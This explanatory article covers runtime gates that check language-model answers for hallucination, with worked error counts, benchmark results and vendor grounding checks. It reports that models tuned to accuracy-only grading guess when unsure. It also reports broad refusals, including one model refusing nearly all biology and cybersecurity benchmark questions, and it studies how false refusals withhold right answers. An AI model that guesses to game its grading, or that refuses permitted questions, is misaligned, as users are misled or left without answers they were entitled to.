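# Runtime controls against language model hallucination: how answers are gated, how the gates are audited, and what refusals cost users

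## What a runtime control is and how its errors are counted

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions. Chatbots, many search tools, and the assistants that some doctors and lawyers use all run on language models. These models sometimes write false statements as fluently as true ones, and such false statements are usually called hallucinations.

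A runtime control checks each of a language model's answers while the product is in use, before the answer reaches the user. It then passes the answer on as drafted, changes it, or tells the user that no answer is available. Before that stage, developers can also make hallucinations rarer by training the model better.

The gate is the part of the product that makes this decision. A typical gate computes a score that estimates how likely the draft is to be right, then compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the gate can change the draft, escalate the question to a person or another model, or refuse. A refusal is any reply that withholds the answer asked for. The operator, the company or institution that runs the product, can choose the threshold before launch using a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with known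 right answers.

No score separates right drafts from wrong ones perfectly, so a gate will let some hallucinations through and withhold some right answers. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

### Two meanings of hallucination

A statement can be factually false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

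A statement can also lack support in the source the model was supposed to use. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease that has no clause on notice and asks how much notice it requires, and the model answers that the lease requires two months. Local law may well require that much, but the lease does not mention it. Conversely, a faithful summary of an outdated leaflet is fully supported by its source but still false.

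Some researchers instead call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the user's prompt. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. A gate can check whether the source supports a draft by comparing the two. To check whether the draft is true, it needs other evidence about the world or an estimate of how reliable the model is on that question.

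### Why models answer when they are unsure

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages.

The paper's argument about pretraining starts from facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling has regularities, but it can't learn birthdays this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but not to label each photograph with the animal's date of birth.

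To turn this into mathematics, the paper compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random, and use the model as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

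where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the text it learned from. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that cannot tell the right date from the others sorts no better than a coin toss, with an error rate near one half, and the bound on its errors in writing then comes close to 100%.

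A second result estimates how often this happens. It builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong right after pretraining.

A system can be built that never hallucinates, such as a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator and set to reply "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a model in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not gone further because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well will guess.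 Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Search tools don't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

Grading by accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, and OpenAI's summary shows how large that difference can be. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%, so o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined 52%.

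These figures are consistent with the incentive account but don't prove it, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess. The account is based on a proof about the best strategy for such a test and on the tally of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under different grading to see whether it guessed less.

They propose a different grading rule. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. It gets one point for a right answer, gets none for "I don't know", and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A gate applies the same kind of cut-off from outside the model, regardless of how the model learned to answer in training.

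### Abstentions and policy refusals

Systems withhold answers for reasons other than doubt. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses the term "abstention" for all cases where a system should decline to answer, whether because nobody could answer the question as asked, because the model's confidence in its answer is too low, or because the request or the answer conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy.

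Counting a gate's errors requires a narrower definition of abstention. Here, an abstention is a refusal the system makes because it is not sure enough of the answer. This includes refusing a question that has no answer, since there is nothing to be sure of. In a policy refusal, the system refuses because the topic or request is not allowed. The model may be able to answer, and lowering the confidence threshold would not release the answer.

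Policy refusals can obscure how often a model refuses because it is unsure. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* covers tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with safeguards on certain subjects. The testing firm Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. It published one set of scores that included substitute answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither set measures how often the model was unsure. An operator who logs policy refusals and refusals due to uncertainty under one heading will have the same problem, and may lower a confidence threshold to reduce refusals that the threshold did not cause.

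### One gate, 1,000 answers

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 answers, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong. A gate withholds 200 of them, 120 wrong and 80 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Withheld | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the share of delivered answers that are wrong. The gate lowers it from 15% (150 of 1,000) to 3.75% (30 of 800).

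Those 30 answers that the gate let through are missed hallucinations. The 80 right answers that it withheld are false refusals. They make up 9.4% of the 850 right answers, which is the share of right answers that users lose. They also make up 40% of the 200 refusals, which is the chance that a given refusal withheld a right answer. Either percentage could be called the "false refusal rate", so the term is unclear unless its denominator is given.

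Judging a gate requires both coverage and selective risk. A gate that withholds everything delivers no wrong answers but is useless. A gate that withholds 200 answers at random has the same 80% coverage as the one in the table, but on average it removes 170 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which leaves selective risk at 15%. The whole fall from 15% to 3.75% in the table therefore comes from the score's ability to pick out wrong drafts. A perfect score would withhold exactly the 150 wrong answers, giving 85% coverage and zero selective risk.

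The gate in the table stops three wrong answers for every two right ones it withholds. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a false refusal.

### Where models stand without a gate

A gate has fewer errors to catch when the model itself declines to answer when it should. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. The model is given hard factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software, with no documents or search tools to consult, and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

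A second model grades each reply. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, the benchmark has three measures:

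- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The last formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. In the example of 1,000 answers, the model without the gate gives 150 wrong answers and no refusals, so its hallucination rate is 150 of 150, or 100%, although 85% of its answers are right. With the gate, the rate is 30 of 230, or 13%.

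In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). The gap between the two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right, and that share is its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

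Small models can do well on this measure by declining most questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, attempted 29% of the questions in the previous version of the test and got 8% right. Its net score of −12 means that it got about 20% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was only 22%, but about 70% of the answers it gave were wrong.

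| | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, no gate | 85% | 15% | 70 | 100% | 15% |
| 1,000 answers, with gate | 77% | 3% | 74 | 13% | 3.75% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | about 57% | 12–13% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 | 22% | about 69% |

MiniCPM5-2B has a much lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2, but a user who acted on its answers would be wrong roughly five times as often, even allowing for some difference between the two versions of the question set.

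The net score also has a weakness, because a model that declines every question gets zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that zero would have earned fourth place among 36 models when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. The best score was then 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the OpenBMB model declined the vast majority of questions and scored −1, while models of similar size that guessed scored between −70 and −89.

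A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability.

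These figures are limited evidence about a product for two reasons. First, the questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, so error rates on everyday questions should be lower. Second, the entry for Claude Fable 5.2 is labelled "Default Fallback". Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in place of the earlier Claude Fable 5, so a score with that label may combine two models' answers.

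AA-Omniscience also tests only whether statements are true. Artificial Analysis uses a separate test, Harvey LAB-AA, to check whether a source supports them. In this test, AI systems carry out 120 legal tasks using case documents. Since version 1.1, the test has checked all work against those documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

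## Where the check sits in a product and what happens when an answer fails

Many products answer questions from documents that the operator supplies, such as a bank's list of fees. Software finds the passages that best match a user's question and gives both to the language model. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the operator several places to stop a wrong answer.

### From the question to the answer

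Suppose a bank charges 1% for international transfers and nothing for domestic ones, as in an example from *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, in the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A customer asks the bank's assistant what it costs to send money abroad.

The product can first check the question with a small classifier. The classifier can block a question on a forbidden topic, which is a policy refusal. It can also let a request for a birthday poem skip the later checks, because a poem makes no factual claims worth verifying. The question about transfers goes on to the search.

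The search scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, and the operator can set a minimum score. If no passage reaches it, the product refuses before the model writes anything, so stopping here takes little compute. But a passage can match closely without containing the answer. If the bank's list covered only domestic transfers, that line could still closely match a question about transfers abroad.

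Next, the model drafts an answer. The operator can use standing instructions to tell the model to use only the passages and to decline if they don't contain the answer. This adds almost no delay or cost, but it works only if the model judges the passages correctly and follows the instructions.

A separate checker then compares the draft with the passages and computes a score. A draft that gives the charge as 1% should score high and reach the customer, while one that gives it as 3% should score low, and the gate then takes the action the operator has chosen.

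Products in which the model uses software tools, such as a booking system, have more places for a check. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products, supports checks at four points: the user's input, the model's request to a tool, the tool's reply and the final output.

### An instruction, a gate, or both

An instruction to decline and a check on the draft can fail on different questions. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested each alone and both together on three OpenAI models, using 50 questions. The supplied text answered ten of them. The models were supposed to decline the other 40: ten with no answer in the text, ten with two contradictory sources, ten with text that was on topic but lacked the answer, and ten unanswerable questions paired with a demand for a confident reply.

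The gate averaged three numbers between 0 and 1 and delivered the draft if the average was at least 0.45. The numbers measured how far three separate answers agreed, how stable the answer was when the question was reworded, and how many of its words appeared in the source. The table gives the share of the 50 questions on which each model hallucinated.

| Model | No control | Instruction | Gate | Both |
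|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each decline one of the ten answerable questions. The gate alone declined none. The refusals remained when both controls were used, because the combination withholds an answer if either control would.

The gate did worst on contradictory sources, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o still hallucinated on seven of the ten questions. The models picked one source and stuck to it, so their answers were stable and used words from the supplied text. Hintsanen reports that the three numbers were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26 in these cases, and even those minimums average 0.46, which is just enough to pass the gate.

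In the main test, combining both controls did no better than the instruction alone for the two stronger models, and it prevented one more error in 50 questions for GPT-3.5-turbo. These results give little support to Hintsanen's conclusion that a product benefits from having both.

The gate did better in a second test, in which Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no source text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to decline on only 62, while the gate stopped all 100. But the gate's third number is always zero when there is no source, so the other two have to be fairly high for anything to pass. A product could get the same result by refusing whenever its search finds nothing, without the 22 model calls per question that the combined system needs.

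The test was small, with 50 questions that Hintsanen wrote by hand, and all three models were old by 2026. The paper presents the system as a demonstration and doesn't recommend it for production. Its most useful finding for an operator is the failure on contradictory sources, because a check that looks only for a passage supporting the draft will miss any passage that contradicts it.

### What the product can do with a failing draft

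The operator has to decide what happens when the score is below the threshold. The table compares the main options. The delays and costs it lists exclude those of the check itself.

| Action | Added delay | Added cost | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | None | None, but the operator has paid for the unused draft | A fixed message |
| Remove unsupported claims | Small | A check that scores each claim | A shorter answer, perhaps without the part that mattered |
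| Regenerate or correct | A second draft and a second check | At least one more model call | A new answer, or a refusal if that fails too |
| Deliver with a warning | None | None | The doubtful answer and a notice |
| Escalate to another model | The second model's response time | A call to that model | Another model's answer |
| Escalate to a person | Minutes to days | Staff time | A later answer |
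| Only log | None | Storage | The draft, unchanged |

Removing a claim can make the rest of the answer misleading. If a draft gives a rule and then an exception, and the exception is removed because the checker finds no support for it, the user sees the rule as if it had no exception.

Correcting a failed answer can also mislead the user. An optional feature in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, still in preview, rewrites unsupported text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate, the draft gives 5%, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." It matches the source's number but omits the date, so the user may take an old rate for today's.

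Logging alone protects nobody, but it lets an operator see what a new gate would have withheld before any user gets a refusal.

### The same refusals with two different actions

Even when a gate stops the same questions, the result can differ greatly depending on what the product does next. Vals AI's two published sets of scores for Claude Fable 5 show this, although that model's safeguards are a policy gate. When the safeguards flag a prompt, developers using the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

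Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, a set-up described in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Its rank fell from second to 94th.

The difference of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Claude Fable 5 refused and Claude Opus 4.8 then got right. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists 92.42% for the older model on its own, so a user with the fallback lost almost no accuracy on this test. Across Vals AI's whole index, the score changed only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the safeguards affect few other subjects.

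Fallback helps less when the second model can't do the task. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI ran a newer version with two fallback models. The fallback models took part in 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench. When Vals AI counted those tasks as failures, the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69%, a difference of 32 tasks, so only about 16% of the tasks with fallback succeeded. By the same calculation, 16 of the 23 tasks with fallback on Terminal-Bench 2.1 succeeded.

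Passing withheld questions to a second model is harder for a hallucination gate than for this policy gate. Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions that current models can answer, but a hallucination gate withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, and a second model may find the same questions difficult. In the example of 1,000 answers, the gate withheld 200 drafts and let 30 wrong answers through. If a second model answers those 200 questions and gets half of them right, the product delivers 130 wrong answers in total. Selective risk rises from 3.75% to 13%, close to the 15% the model had with no gate. The second model's answers therefore need a gate as well.

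The product also has to detect the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, with one field that marks it as a refusal and another that names the policy area. Software that looks only for errors will miss it. Retrying with a second model also costs more, because the customer normally pays for that model to process the earlier conversation again. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a credit that removes this double charge for Claude Fable 5.

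When a product switches models automatically, users may not know which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

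### Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models, and its contextual grounding check is a ready-made gate for answers based on documents. The operator supplies the source text, the user's question and the draft answer. The check returns a grounding score, which estimates whether the source supports the draft, and a relevance score, which estimates whether the draft answers the question.

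In an AWS example, the source states that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. If the draft names London as the capital of Japan, the grounding score should be low. If the draft says that London is the capital of the UK, the grounding score should be high but the relevance score low, because the user asked about Japan.

The operator can set a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score. AWS doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. With both thresholds at 0.7, a draft fails if either score is below 0.7. AWS calls every such failure a hallucination, but a draft that is true and supported but irrelevant isn't one. An operator who wants to count hallucinations should therefore record the two scores separately.

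The operator also chooses between the two actions in AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* for when an answer fails. BLOCK replaces the draft with a fixed message. NONE delivers the draft and reports the failure only in the request's technical record. The operator has to build anything else, such as a second attempt or a call to a person.

The check accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 characters of question and 5,000 characters of draft answer. In English, that is very roughly 16,000 words of source and 800 words of answer. A long contract can exceed the source limit, and a detailed report can exceed the answer limit.

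AWS offers the check in two tiers. In the Classic tier, anything that the source doesn't state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. For example, if the source gives a monthly fee of $10 and a customer asks for the annual cost, $120 is the right answer. But the source doesn't contain that figure, so the score may drop and the customer may get a false refusal. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and gives more consistent scores to answers that mean the same thing in different words.

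Classic is the default tier. Standard is available in fewer places and requires the operator to let AWS process requests in more than one of its regions. The same answer can get different scores in the two tiers, so a threshold that works in one may not work in the other. Updating the gate's settings without specifying the tier resets the gate to Classic, which could increase refusals even if the operator hasn't changed the threshold.

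### HaluGate

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, introduced HaluGate in December 2025. It checks answers against data that the model has fetched with a tool, such as a database. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model writes that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

HaluGate works in four steps:

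1. A classifier decides whether the question calls for facts. It was right 96.4% of the time on vLLM's validation data. If it wrongly labels a factual question as creative, the answer gets no further check.
2. The software extracts the tool's data from the conversation.
3. A detector marks each piece of the answer that the data doesn't support, here "1950" and "500 meters".
4. Another model compares each marked passage with the data. It drops the mark if the data supports the passage after all. Otherwise it labels the passage as a contradiction or as unverifiable.

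vLLM measured the delay of each step in milliseconds. Half of requests finish a step within the median time, and 99% finish it within the time in the last column.

| Step | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the question | 12 | 28 |
| Extract the data | 1 | 3 |
| Mark unsupported text | 45 | 89 |
| Compare marked text with the data | 18 | 42 |
| Sum | 76 | 162 |

vLLM gives 5 to 30 seconds as the typical time a model takes to write an answer, and 2 to 5 seconds for a check by a large model such as GPT-4, so HaluGate adds little. Long sources take more time. The detector alone needs about 125 milliseconds for a source of 4,000 tokens, the word pieces that models read, and about 365 for 16,000.

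Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. vLLM reports that the detector on its own misses nearly half of hallucinations, and that a third of its marks are false alarms. The final comparison can remove false alarms, but it checks only text the detector has already marked, so the full system must miss at least as many hallucinations as the detector alone.

When an answer fails, HaluGate can block it, add a warning to its text, only log the problem, or add a warning to the response's headers, which software reads but users don't see. vLLM's sample configuration uses the headers. The user then receives the false date and height unless the product's own software acts on the warning.

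If a factual question comes with no tool data, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with, so it marks the response as unverified. The label at least distinguishes the response from answers that passed the check.

### How Google's and Microsoft's services differ

The check described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* returns scores and citations, and the product's developers decide what to do with the answer. It accepts 200 passages of up to 10,000 characters each, which is 20 times as much source text as Bedrock accepts. It takes less than half a second.

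Google treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as supported only if every part of it is supported. In its example, a two-sentence answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, then names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. The second sentence fails because Pitt wasn't in the film, even though Winslet was, and the answer's overall score is 0.54.

The overall score is roughly the share of supported sentences, so a long answer can pass with an invented sentence in it. If one sentence in ten is invented, the score could still be near 0.9, well above a threshold of 0.7. Google can also score each sentence separately, and an operator who wants to stop single errors should apply the threshold to the lowest of those scores.

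Microsoft's groundedness check has a fast mode that returns only a verdict of grounded or ungrounded. A slower mode explains what is wrong with each unsupported passage, and Microsoft recommends it for development. Operators can choose a medical or a general setting, and the service works best in English. In Foundry, the check works for models but not yet for agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. An operator can include it in an agent's set of checks, but it will have no effect.

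### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, which engineers call streaming. Streaming makes the wait feel shorter, but a gate can't check the whole answer until the model has finished writing it. The product must either hold text back until the check is done or let the user read it before then.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock checks each piece of text before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately and checks it in the background. If it finds a problem, it blocks the text that follows, but the user may already have read the part that failed.

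Holding back each small piece of an answer until it has been checked solves only part of the problem. For streamed answers from Bedrock agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, which is shorter than many sentences. A piece that short can end before it makes a claim that can be checked, as in "The charge for sending money abroad is". Smaller pieces allow faster rejection but may require more calls to the checker, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers software that connects products to AWS's checks. When a later piece fails, the user has already seen the earlier ones and is left with an incomplete answer.

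Relevance is even harder to check in pieces. Bedrock treats a response as relevant if any piece is relevant, so it can't mark a response irrelevant until it has checked the last piece. If the answer is streamed, the user may have read all of it by then.

An operator who can't accept this has to hold back the whole answer until the check is done. The user then waits for the model to finish, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds by vLLM's estimate, plus the time for the check. That wait may be reasonable for a question about a drug dose but annoying for one about opening hours, and a product can treat the two differently. HaluGate's header warnings also require a complete answer, because headers normally go out before the text.

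According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the groundedness check in Microsoft's built-in filter works only with streaming, and only in four regions. An operator that wants to use the check and hold back the answer until it is complete has to receive the stream on its own server and release the text at the end.

### When the checker itself fails

If a checker crashes or takes too long, the product has a draft but no score. Microsoft's content filter still delivers the answer when this happens. The request returns the normal success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to look for this entry. Without that check, a product will treat the unfiltered answer like one that passed.

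A gate fails open if it delivers unchecked answers and fails closed if it withholds them. Suppose the checker in the example of 1,000 answers is down for 50 questions of average difficulty. If the gate fails open, the product delivers 36 wrong answers instead of 30. If it fails closed, the product delivers about 29 wrong answers but withholds about 119 right ones instead of 80. During the outage, failing closed withholds between five and six right answers for each wrong one it stops, because there are no scores to separate them.

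Failing closed, or withholding the answer when the check can't run, is worthwhile only where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one. Otherwise, the product can retry the check within a time limit and, if there is still no score, deliver the answer marked as unchecked. Either way, the product should record "no score" as a separate result. If it records a pass instead, an outage of the check will look like a period without model errors.

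Some failures produce no error. For example, if an operator assigns a groundedness check to a Foundry agent, the check never runs. An operator can catch these failures by regularly sending the gate a draft known to be false and confirming that the gate stops it.

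## How a system estimates that an answer is wrong

A gate scores a draft on evidence that usually accompanies a right answer, such as the probability of the words, the agreement among several attempts or the match with a source. It relies on this evidence because it has no right answer to compare the draft with, so it misses errors that leave the evidence unchanged.

### What makes a score good

Researchers often rate a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right draft scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three right drafts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right draft scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every right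 draft above every wrong one give 1.

If a score has only two values, pass and fail, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong drafts it stops and the share of right drafts it passes. The gate in the example of 1,000 answers stopped 120 of 150 wrong drafts (80%) and passed 770 of 850 right ones (91%), so its balanced accuracy is 85%.

Calibration is separate from AUROC. If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the drafts that score 0.8 are right. A model that is right 85% of the time and scores every draft 0.85 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. *System Switch* (2026) compared five small models that were right on 54% to 60% of 600 command questions. The two best-calibrated models ranked in the middle by AUROC, and the two most accurate ranked last. An operator who picks a threshold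 from a calibration set needs a high AUROC more than well-calibrated scores.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the token probabilities, although not every commercial service shares them with customers.

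Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of those exact words, not of the fact they express. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.36. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but two phrasings of the same fact still split the probability between them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) points out that training doesn't necessarily make the probabilities match how often answers are right. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated.

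A product can instead ask the model how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. This takes only a few extra tokens, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the reply depends on how the product words the question. Models also tend to overstate their confidence. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 73% of models' replies had the highest possible confidence, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%. When most drafts get the top score, a threshold can't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones that share it.

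Asking a model for its confidence after it has answered, rather than before, doesn't reliably help. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two. On trivia questions, confidence after answering was hardly better calibrated, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse. Token probabilities and stated confidence also don't reveal a falsehood that the model has learned well, because both can be high.

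### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. A product can therefore have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy compares the answers by meaning, so different phrasings of the same answer count as agreement. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations.

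Suppose the model answers a question ten times. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and the ten answers form groups of seven, two and one. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30 nats. A gate treats high entropy as a sign that the model is guessing.

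The entropy is a property of the question, so it is 0.80 whether the draft belongs to the group of seven or is the single outlier. A gate should therefore also check which group the draft is in. A question with many right answers, such as a request to name a French river, can produce high entropy and a false refusal. The method is also expensive because it requires ten extra answers and comparisons between them, though the product can request the answers in parallel to save time.

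Its main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats. When DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and both are wrong. Answers that fall into two groups can't have an entropy above ln 2, or 0.69, so these ten wrong answers would look safer than the example above. If the model had given the same wrong number ten times, the entropy would have been zero.

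Varying the question exposes some unstable answers that plain repetition misses. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options. Reordering the options turned substantially more right answers into wrong ones than repeating the question unchanged. But checking for agreement won't reveal a wrong answer that every version of the question produces.

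### Comparing each claim with the source

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a draft, software splits it into claims and pairs each claim with each retrieved passage. The score for the whole draft can be the average of the claims' support scores or the lowest of them. HaluGate uses an entailment model in its last step. These models can be small and fast, but they have to score every pair, and ten claims with five passages make 50 pairs.

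This check can catch an error the model repeats every time, as long as a passage covers the point. It can fail when the support is spread across several passages. If one passage says a shop closes at six and another says it closes an hour earlier on Sundays, neither passage alone supports the claim that it closes at five on Sundays.

The check also takes the source as correct, so it passes a draft that repeats the source's own errors.

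### Classifiers that read the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Developers can collect the activations for answers they have marked as right or wrong, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier adds little delay because the model computes the activations anyway. However, the operator needs access to the activations, which many commercial services don't give, and has to retrain the classifier after switching models.

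The classifier can detect an error only if the model's activations differ from those for right answers. If the model has learned a false fact as firmly as a true one, the activations may not differ.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how well several scores distinguish questions with an answer from questions without one, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over the ten models and three datasets.

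| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | How far the activations of several answers differ | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | How far the meanings of several answers differ | 0.53 |
| Multi-LLM | Whether different models agree | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | Activations, read by a classifier | 0.71 |
| HaMI | Activations at selected tokens, read by a classifier | 0.84 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' classifier | Parts of the network that favour answering or declining | 0.86 |

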